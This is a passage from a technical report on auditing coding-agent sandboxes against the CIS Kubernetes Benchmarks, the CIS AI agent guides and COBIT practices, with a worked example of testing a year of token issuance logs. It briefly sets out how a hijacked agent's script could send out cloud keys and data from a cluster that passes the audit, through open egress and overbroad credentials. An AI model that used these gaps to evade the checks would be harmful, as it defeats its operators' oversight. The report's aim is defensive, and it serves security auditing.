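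A pod with the hardened specification described earlier would do well on the items about service accounts, privileges and seccomp. Item 5.1.5, on default service accounts, is useful because every pod in a namespace (a named division of the cluster) uses the same default account unless its specification names another. If an administrator gives that account extra permissions for a deployment tool, the agent's pod gets them too.

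Tenable's *CIS Kubernetes Benchmark v1.8.0 L2 Master* lists the items on network policies for every namespace, seccomp profiles, root containers and whether the audit log covers key security concerns at Level 2. An organisation that aimed only for Level 1 could leave all of these out and still report full compliance.

The advice on secrets suits ordinary programs better than agents. Item 5.4.1 recommends storing secrets in files rather than environment variables, which would reduce accidental leaks like those in Goel's experiment. But a hijacked agent's script can read a file in the sandbox just as easily as an environment variable. Item 5.4.2, on external secret storage, is closer to what an agent needs, although it helps little if the pod fetches the secret and keeps a copy.

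The log retention suggested in the benchmarks may also be too short for investigating a hijacking. The logging items suggest keeping audit logs for 30 days, with up to 10 old files of 100 MB each, or other values that suit the cluster. Including the current file, that is about 1.1 GB, or 1.1 million records if an average record takes one kilobyte. A cluster that starts thousands of sandboxes a day could overwrite the oldest records well before the 30 days are up. An operator who wants to trace tokens issued months ago has to copy the log elsewhere.

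### What the Benchmarks advise on runtimes

None of the 130 item titles in version 1.9.0 of the Kubernetes Benchmark mentions RuntimeClass, gVisor, Kata Containers or any other stronger runtime. One likely reason is that, according to Google Cloud, the Benchmark is written for open-source Kubernetes and meant to apply as widely as possible across distributions. Many clusters run only the organisation's own reviewed software, and requiring a second kernel for every pod would use more memory and slow them down for little benefit.

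The GKE Benchmark is more specific because Google supplies gVisor with the service. Version 1.9.0 still advises operators to consider GKE Sandbox for untrusted workloads. Tenable's *5.10.3 Consider GKE Sandbox for running untrusted workloads* explains that a flaw in the container runtime or host kernel could let code escape and affect the node or another customer's data. It gives the example of organisations that let users upload and run code. An agent that writes its own code presents the same risk, even if all its users are employees.

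The item has three weaknesses as a check on agents:

- It asks operators to consider the sandbox, and Trend Micro lists it at Level 2 in version 1.7, so a Level 1 assessment omits it.
- Its remediation creates a pool of nodes with gVisor turned on. A cluster could have such a pool while the agent's pod, missing its `runtimeClassName` line, runs under runc on another one.
- Parts of the text are old. It gives 1.12.6-gke.8 as the minimum node version and refers to PodSecurityPolicies, which Kubernetes removed in version 1.25.

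The item also lists features that don't work with GKE Sandbox, including graphics processors, port forwarding, seccomp profiles and the setting that stops a program from gaining privileges. The text is old, so operators should check this list against Google's current documentation. If the list is still right about seccomp, a pod can have the correct seccomp line in its definition but the profile will have no effect, though this matters less under gVisor than under runc.

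### A cluster that passes

Suppose a company runs the test-fixing agent on its own Kubernetes cluster in AWS, and an auditor checks the cluster against both levels of version 1.9.0 of the benchmark. The cluster's admission rules block privileged pods, host namespaces and added capabilities. The API server keeps an audit log. The agent's pod has its own service account, doesn't run as root, uses the standard seccomp profile and sets `automountServiceAccountToken: false`.

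The pod also runs under runc. AWS exchanges its projected token for keys that last an hour and cover forty storage buckets. The network policy in its namespace restricts only incoming traffic, so the agent can connect to any outside address.

| Weakness | Closest items | Why the cluster passes |
|---|---|---|
| The code shares the host's kernel | 5.7.2, 5.7.3 | the seccomp profile and security settings are in place, and no item covers the runtime |
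| The AWS keys last an hour and cover forty buckets | 5.1.6, 5.4.1 | the pod doesn't mount the default Kubernetes token, and the keys aren't in an environment variable |
| Outbound traffic is open | 5.3.1, 5.3.2 | the network software supports policies, and every namespace has one |
| Nobody records which files the agent reads | 1.2.16, 3.2.1, 3.2.2 | the audit log covers calls to Kubernetes, not to AWS storage |

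An experienced auditor might still notice that the network policy allows all outbound traffic, since item 5.3.2 is checked manually. But an auditor who checks only that each namespace has a policy will pass the item. The lifetime and scope of the AWS keys are set in AWS, so an auditor who examines only Kubernetes won't see them.

After a hijacking, the attacker's script could send out the AWS keys and the contents of all forty buckets without exploiting a flaw in the cluster or changing any setting the auditor checked.

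Other mistakes would make the same cluster fail the benchmark. Check 5.1.5 should catch the pod using the default service account, 5.2.5 should catch admission rules that let the pod share the host's network, and 5.3.2 should catch a new namespace for agents that has no network policy.

Cloud providers' own guidance covers some of what the benchmarks miss. Google Cloud's *Best practices for hardening your cluster's security* warns that a node's service account may have more permissions than it needs, and recommends separate identities for workloads. The agent in the example already has its own identity on AWS, but whoever set up its role gave it access to too many buckets.

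### The value of a pass

The best reason to use the Benchmarks is that they recommend changing the Kubernetes defaults that suit agents badly, such as the mounted token and open egress, and give commands for checking and fixing them. An operator working without such a list would probably miss some of these defaults. Cloud providers also help keep the lists usable. For example, Google Cloud worked with CIS on GKE Benchmarks that contain more than 80 recommended controls and identify which ones are relevant to Google Cloud customers.

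A pass also makes other evidence, such as the broker's log, easier to trust. If any pod could run as privileged, a hijacked agent might take over its node, read other pods' tokens and interfere with a broker running there. The log would then not reliably show what the attacker could reach.

But the example shows that a high score is weak evidence of an agent's security. The Benchmarks check how an operator configured the cluster, whereas the damage from a hijacking depends mostly on what the agent's credentials allow and where its traffic can go. CIS presents the Benchmarks as one part of a security programme, alongside applying patches promptly. A cluster with perfect settings can still run an old kernel with a known flaw, and under runc the agent's code can attack that kernel directly.

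Operators can fill some of the gaps by writing their own items in the same format. An item on runtimes, which is not part of any CIS Benchmark, could look like this:

- Title: Ensure that pods running agent-written code use an approved sandbox runtime (Automated).
- Rationale: Under runc, one exploitable flaw in the host's kernel can let the code escape.
- Audit: Run the command below. Any pod in the `agents` namespace with `<none>` or an unapproved class fails.
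- Remediation: Add `runtimeClassName: gvisor` to the sandbox template, and have the cluster reject pods without it.

```bash
kubectl get pods -n agents \
  -o custom-columns=NAME:.metadata.name,RUNTIME:.spec.runtimeClassName
```

It is better to test egress directly than to check the policy. The auditor can start a sandbox from the normal template and try to reach an address that isn't on the approved list. The auditor can also inspect the credentials that sandbox receives and compare their permissions and expiry with what the task needs. This comparison would reveal both the forty buckets and the one-hour keys.

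### The CIS Controls and their AI guides

The CIS Controls are a separate publication from the Benchmarks. They describe 18 broad areas of security for a whole organisation, such as keeping an inventory of its equipment, and divide each area into smaller safeguards. They don't specify settings for particular products. CIS links the two through safeguard 4.1, which is to establish and maintain a secure configuration process. It treats the whole Kubernetes Benchmark as addressing that safeguard, so an organisation with a perfect Benchmark score may still not have implemented most of the Controls.

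In April 2026, CIS (2026) released three Companion Guides that apply the Controls to language models, agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (CIS, 2026) interprets version 8.1 of the Controls for systems that plan and use tools. CIS summarises the requirements for agents in *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* and those for MCP in *Securing the Integration Protocol*.

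| Subject | CIS's summary for agents | CIS's summary for MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Confining code | a strict list of permitted tools and limits on privileges; no mention of sandboxes | limits on network addresses and checks on tool inputs; no mention of sandboxes |
| Non-human identities | identity and access checks for every tool call | tokens tied to an identity, with a limited scope and audience |
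| Token life | not mentioned | token validation, but no maximum lifetime |
| Logging | a trace of every action | identifiers rather than sensitive content |

The security industry calls the accounts, keys and tokens that programs use "non-human identities". The advice on them closely matches the IETF drafts on agent identity. The MCP summary also warns against token passthrough, in which a tool server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. If the server that reads the test's data file did this, the storage service couldn't distinguish the server's requests from the agent's. Logging identifiers rather than content helps with matching token IDs between logs, as long as the logged identifiers include the token's ID.

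The advice on confining code is less useful for an agent that writes scripts. A list of permitted tools can remove a shell that the agent doesn't need, but the agent fixing the test needs one. The agent guide also encourages guardrails that check each action against fixed rules before it happens. Such a rule can allow or block a script but can't reliably predict what the script will do. CIS's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) describes a similar principle, in which an operator grants each capability individually. But an operator who lets a coding agent run code also gives it many other capabilities.

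The agent guide distinguishes between runtimes managed by a provider, those managed by the organisation itself and those on a local machine. "Runtime" here means the system that runs the agent, not a container runtime like runc. Who manages the runtime affects who can apply a Benchmark, because a customer can't scan a vendor's cluster.

Astrix Security and Cequence Security co-wrote the guides with CIS. Astrix was the principal author of the guides on language models and agents and contributed to the one on MCP, according to *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* (Sander, 2026). Sander is a field chief technology officer at Astrix, which sells protection for non-human identities. CIS credits Astrix with the guides' strong emphasis on identity, authorisation and managing credentials throughout their life. Cequence sells protection for applications and the interfaces between them.

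Cequence already uses the MCP guide to market its AI Gateway, which *CIS MCP Security Guide* (Dasher, 2026) says puts the guide's recommendations into practice. One feature ties a token to the network address that first used it. That would stop a thief who copied the token to another machine, but a hijacked agent's script runs in the sandbox, so it would normally have the right address.

These commercial interests don't make the guides wrong. Sander's main rule, that a model's output must never count as authorisation, is also why Hartman's broker ignores an agent's reasons for a request. But they may help explain why the summaries cover identities and gateways in much more detail than kernels. An operator who follows the guides should make a separate decision about the runtime.

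Sander recommends starting with the first two Controls, which call for an inventory of equipment and software, and extending that inventory to agents, tool servers and the credentials that connect them. This can cover agents that a Benchmark scan misses, since a scan examines only the clusters it is run on. TechInformed's *CIS extends security controls to AI agents and MCP access* cites a Cloud Security Alliance study in which 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. Many such agents may run on laptops, where no Kubernetes check would find them.

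In July, CIS (2026) added a spreadsheet for tracking the safeguards across models, agents and MCP components and recording who is responsible for each. A completed spreadsheet records an organisation's own view of its progress, like Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance*. Microsoft mapped its agent governance tools to 42 relevant safeguards and rated 28 as fully addressed, 10 as partly addressed and 4 as gaps. It calls this a self-assessment and tells organisations to carry out their own with qualified auditors.

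## Issuance logs as audit evidence under COBIT's DSS domain

COBIT describes what organisations have to manage and leaves the choice of settings and products to them, whereas a CIS Benchmark item gives a setting and a command that checks it. COBIT doesn't specify a maximum token lifetime, so the operator has to set one, justify it and produce records showing that the broker kept to it.

### From domain to activity

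ISACA's *COBIT 2019 Framework* (2018) divides the governance and management of information technology into 40 objectives in five domains. Each objective has a process made up of several practices, and each practice has a list of activities. For example:

- Domain: Deliver, Service and Support (DSS)
- Objective: DSS05, Managed Security Services
- Practice: DSS05.04, Manage user identity and logical access
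- Activity: maintain an audit trail of access to information, depending on its sensitivity and on regulatory requirements

Even the activity doesn't specify a log format or a retention period. ISACA states that COBIT "does not make or prescribe any IT-related decisions". It describes which decisions an organisation should take, how, and who should take them. An organisation needs another source alongside COBIT for technical detail. In one worked example, ISACA's *Integrating MITRE With COBIT* starts from five goals, which lead to about 35 of COBIT's 40 objectives. It then maps only DSS05 to a more technical framework from the research organisation MITRE.

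Each activity also has a capability level, up to a maximum of 5. A process reaches a level once the organisation performs all of that level's activities successfully. In DSS05.04, the audit trail and the regular review of accounts are both at level 4, so an organisation aiming for level 3 could leave out both. An auditor should ask about the target level before treating a missing log as a failure.

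*COBIT 7 adds AI risk scenarios to ISACA's governance framework* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports that the new edition expands the activities and adds AI scenarios to the risk profile organisations use to tailor COBIT. The wording of a practice may therefore differ between editions, so an operator should ask which one the auditor uses.

ISACA has also updated ITAF, its standards for IT auditors. The fifth edition came out on 26 February 2026, according to BriefGlance's *ISACA Updates Audit Framework to Address AI, Digital Trust*. The new edition adds guidance on auditing AI, and CPA Practice Advisor's *ISACA Revamps IT Audit Framework* lists data analytics and continuous assurance in its wider scope. Both techniques are useful for auditing a broker that issues thousands of tokens a day.

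### Five practices and their records

ISACA published COBIT 2019 before companies ran coding agents, so the links to agents in this table are inferences. For example, DSS05.04 covers internal, external and temporary users, and the table counts an agent's session as a temporary user.

| Practice | Requirement, in short | Control for the agent | Record that shows it operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSS05.02, network and connectivity security | protect information over every kind of connection | egress only through the proxy | log of allowed and refused connections; results of attempts to reach an unlisted address |
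| DSS05.04, user identity and logical access | give users the access that the business requires | an attested identity for each session, and narrow, short-lived tokens | issuance log; history of the broker's policy |
| DSS05.07, vulnerabilities and security events | manage vulnerabilities and watch for unauthorised access | a patched sandbox runtime; alerts on credential use that the broker didn't authorise | runtime version on each node over time; alerts and the resulting tickets |
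| DSS06.03, roles, access privileges and levels of authority | separate duties and authorise access to information | a fixed scope for each type of task, set by someone who doesn't run the agent | approvals of policy changes; the broker's refusals |
| DSS06.05, traceability and accountability | trace information to the event it came from and to accountable parties | identifiers that connect the developer's request, the session, its tokens and their use | matched issuance and use logs |

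Some of the metrics ISACA suggests for each practice suit agents well. One for DSS05.07, the time taken to fix vulnerabilities, would show whether a sandbox product is slow to install runtime fixes. One for DSS05.04 compares the number of accounts with the number of authorised users or staff. This works for people but is less useful for a broker that creates an identity for every session, because the identities will soon far outnumber the company's employees. Counting valid tokens whose session has already ended would be more informative.

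DSS06.03 requires an organisation to remove access immediately when somebody changes role or leaves. For an agent, the closest equivalent is the end of its task, when the broker can stop issuing tokens.

DSS06.05 needs the most additional work. Besides matching tokens with their use, the operator has to record who started each session. ISACA suggests measuring the completeness of the traceable transaction log as a percentage. For the agent that fixes tests, the operator could calculate the share of pull requests that an auditor can trace to a named developer and a recorded request.

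An auditor may have to ask for these logs explicitly. COBIT lists the information each practice receives from other practices. MEA04.07, the practice for testing controls, receives "access logs" from DSS05.05, which covers physical access to buildings and equipment. COBIT treats security event logs and transaction records as internal to the practices that produce them. An auditor who requested only the listed inputs could therefore receive physical entry records but no records from the broker.

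### Mappings between the CIS Controls and COBIT

Many organisations already collect evidence for the CIS Controls and would like to reuse it. ISACA lists related guidance for each practice, including version 6.1 of the Controls, from 2016:

| COBIT practice | Related CIS Controls, version 6.1 |
|---|---|
| DSS05.02 | 9, network ports, protocols and services; 11, secure configuration of network devices |
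| DSS05.04 | 1 and 2, inventories of devices and software; 5, administrative privileges; 16, account monitoring |
| DSS05.07 | maintenance, monitoring and analysis of audit logs |
| DSS06.03 | 5, administrative privileges |
| DSS06.05 | none |

CIS has since reorganised the Controls, so these numbers can mislead. Control 5, for example, now covers account management in general.

CIS has published its own newer mappings to COBIT 2019, one for version 8 of the Controls (CIS, 2021) and one for version 8.1 and its safeguards (*Controls v8.1 Mapping to ISACA COBIT 19*, 2025). CIS has also mapped early editions of its Docker, Kubernetes and AKS Benchmarks to version 8 of the Controls. An operator can therefore find the safeguard for a Benchmark item, then look it up in the COBIT mapping.

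This helps an auditor find evidence, but each step loses detail. A pass on the service account item shows that pods don't mount a Kubernetes token unnecessarily. DSS05.04 covers every user's access to information, so the pass can't show that the organisation carries out the whole practice.

Other organisations have also published mappings. Open Security Architecture's *AU-02 Auditable Events* links a US government control on event logging to DSS06.05, a practice for which ISACA lists no related guidance. It also links the control to several safeguards in CIS Control 8, which covers audit logs. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) classifies how closely each COBIT practice matches one of its own controls. These classifications are more useful than a plain list because two texts can overlap without being equivalent. All these mappings use COBIT 2019, so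 operators should check them against COBIT 7 before relying on them.

### Good design and a year of operation

An auditor has to determine whether a control would achieve its purpose if it worked as described, and whether it worked that way for the whole period. COBIT's Monitor, Evaluate and Assess (MEA) domain has a separate practice for each. MEA04.06 covers design effectiveness, and MEA04.07 covers operating effectiveness.

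Suppose a company adopts a control that no agent token may last longer than 15 minutes or exceed its approved scope. To assess the design, the auditor reads the broker's policy, follows one request through the system and asks who is responsible for the control. The auditor also checks whether each type of credential can meet the limit. AWS keys can, but GitHub's installation tokens last an hour, so the design fails if the broker gives them to the agent, however good the records are.

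The company could fix this by keeping GitHub tokens in an injecting proxy and defining an agent token as one that the broker delivers into a sandbox. The hour-long tokens in the proxy would then need a separate control.

Evidence of operation must cover the whole year. A copy of the policy from 30 November shows a 15-minute limit on that day, but somebody might have raised it to an hour in March and lowered it again in April. A Benchmark scan has the same limitation because it records the configuration at the time of the scan. COSO (2026), whose internal control framework many companies use, lists frequent configuration changes among the risks of generative AI. Its new guidance includes templates for testing controls and metrics for collecting audit evidence.

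An issuance log can provide evidence for the whole year because it contains a dated record of every token. ISACA wants auditors to look for direct and indirect evidence that a control achieved its purpose. For this control, each token's expiry and scope are direct evidence, while staff training on the policy would be indirect.

### Testing a year of tokens

The numbers in this example are invented. The audit period runs from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026.

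The log has 1,260,000 records. The population, the full set of items the control applies to, is the 1,200,000 records for tokens that the broker delivered into sandboxes, including any it issued under an emergency procedure. The other 60,000 records cover refusals, which produced no token, and tokens that stayed in the proxy.

To test whether the log is complete, the auditor starts from records that the broker doesn't produce. For AWS keys, these are the CloudTrail entries, which the auditor gets directly from AWS instead of from the broker's team. CloudTrail shows 400,012 sets of keys for the agents' roles, but the broker's log has only 400,000.

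All 12 missing sets trace back to an engineer who had assumed an agent's role by hand while debugging. The engineer's laptop had permission to do this, and nobody had noticed. Where a service keeps no record of issued tokens, the auditor must rely on its use log, which records only tokens that were used.

Both logs have to go back to the start of the period. A company that kept its audit logs for only the 30 days that the Kubernetes Benchmark suggests would have nothing to compare for the other eleven months.

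Auditors traditionally check a sample of the population. If the auditor picks 60 tokens at random and finds nothing wrong, the true share of bad tokens is below about 4.9% with 95% confidence, but that could still be about 58,000 tokens. If the log contains 240 bad tokens, a sample of 60 has only a 1.2% chance of including one. The auditor would have to check about 15,000 tokens to have a 95% chance of finding one.

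**Query every record.** A database can check all 1,200,000 tokens at once. This query assumes that the `issuance` table holds only the population and has one row for each token and scope:

```sql
SELECT i.token_id, i.agent_id, i.issued_at, i.expires_at, i.scope
FROM issuance i
WHERE i.issued_at >= '2025-12-01'
  AND i.issued_at <  '2026-12-01'
  AND (i.expires_at IS NULL
       OR i.expires_at > i.issued_at + INTERVAL '15 minutes'
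       OR NOT EXISTS (
            SELECT 1 FROM approved_scopes a
            WHERE a.task_type = i.task_type
              AND a.scope = i.scope
              AND i.issued_at >= a.valid_from
              AND i.issued_at <  a.valid_to));
```

The check for a missing expiry is easy to forget, but without it the query omits tokens that have no expiry, unless their scope is also wrong, because the database can't calculate how long they lasted. The `approved_scopes` table should come from signed approvals of policy changes. If it came from the broker's current settings, the query would show only that the broker had followed them, even if nobody had approved them.

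The sample is still useful, because the query tests only what the log contains. For each of the 60 tokens, the auditor can compare the logged expiry with the service's own record and check that the policy approval is genuine.

**Treat the exceptions.** The query returns 240 tokens, and the completeness test found 12 more sets of keys.

| Exception | Number | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| AWS keys that lasted an hour | 228 | for one morning in March, the broker's requests to AWS left out the duration, so AWS used its default |
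| tokens with unapproved write access | 9 | somebody put a policy change into use two days before its owner approved it |
| tokens with no recorded expiry | 3 | unknown |
| AWS keys missing from the log | 12 | an engineer bypassed the broker |

The exceptions amount to about 0.02% of all tokens, but the auditor can't dismiss them, because the control allows none. The 228 hour-long keys came from a single mistake, and the auditor should find out how the team discovered it. The 12 missing sets matter more, though there are fewer of them, because an attacker who took over the engineer's laptop could have used the same route around the broker.

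The auditor then checks the use logs for harm. Suppose agents used five of the hour-long keys after the first 15 minutes, each time to read a file they had permission to read. The exception is then less serious, but it is still an exception. COBIT's practice for control deficiencies, MEA02.04, requires the organisation to record each exception, make someone responsible for resolving it and look for the root cause.

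An auditor could reasonably report that the 15-minute limit worked except on one morning in March, but that the company didn't adequately control who could assume the agents' roles.

### Continuous access reviews

In many organisations, a manager checks a list of accounts every few months to confirm that each person still needs the access shown. If the reviews are 90 days apart, an unnecessary permission granted at a random time goes unreviewed for 45 days on average. A broker applies its policy every time an agent requests a token, and if the operator ran the audit query daily, an unapproved scope would show up after half a day on average.

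The results are also easier to check. Another auditor can run the same query on the same records and should get the same answer, whereas a manager's signature on a list doesn't show whether the manager read it. COBIT already allows for this kind of evidence, since MEA02.02 includes continuous monitoring as a way to show that controls work.

The log can also help operators review the policy itself. If the policy lets the agent write to a bucket but no session has requested write access in 90 days, the operator can probably remove that permission. Somebody still has to review the policy, because a query that compares tokens with approved scopes won't show that an approved scope is too broad.

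Queries do most of the review of logs this large. The company in the example issues about 3,300 tokens a day, and a person who took ten seconds to read each record would need more than nine hours. The queries are useful only if they don't flag every connection and somebody responds to the results. An auditor should therefore ask for the tickets that followed the alerts, and can test the process by having the operator create a harmless exception and timing the response.

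Automatic approval is a harder problem because Hartman's format lists the approver of a low-risk request as `auto`, while DSS05.04 calls for "designated management individuals" to authorise changes to access rights. ISACA also holds that people can't share accountability. ISACA's *IS Audit Basics* describes a company whose patching policy defined the roles of business owner, system owner and application owner, but which had not officially appointed anyone to them. The auditor judged this unacceptable.

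A company also cannot make the software accountable. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal ruled against the airline and made it compensate a customer. ISACA's *COBIT A Practical Guide for AI Governance* cites the case as an example of missing accountability for an AI system's output.

Ideally, a named person approves each version of the policy, and the broker records which version it applied to each request. An auditor could then trace any automatic approval to a person. Hartman's format has no field for the policy version, so the operator has to add one. This approach works well for a narrow rule, such as one that lets test-fixing agents read a single data file, because the approver knows what the rule permits. If the rule allows any storage request that looks normal for the agent, the approver has accepted decisions that nobody can list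 in advance.

The remaining objection is that the broker produces the evidence for its own audit. COBIT requires auditors to be independent of the function they examine, but an auditor who relies entirely on the broker's log still depends on the team that runs it. In the example, only AWS's records revealed the 12 missing sets of keys. Signed checkpoints wouldn't have helped, because the broker never issued those keys. The comparison with AWS is much less useful if the same administrator controls the broker and the company's CloudTrail settings. The company should therefore send a copy of the CloudTrail records to a separate account that the broker's administrators can't change.
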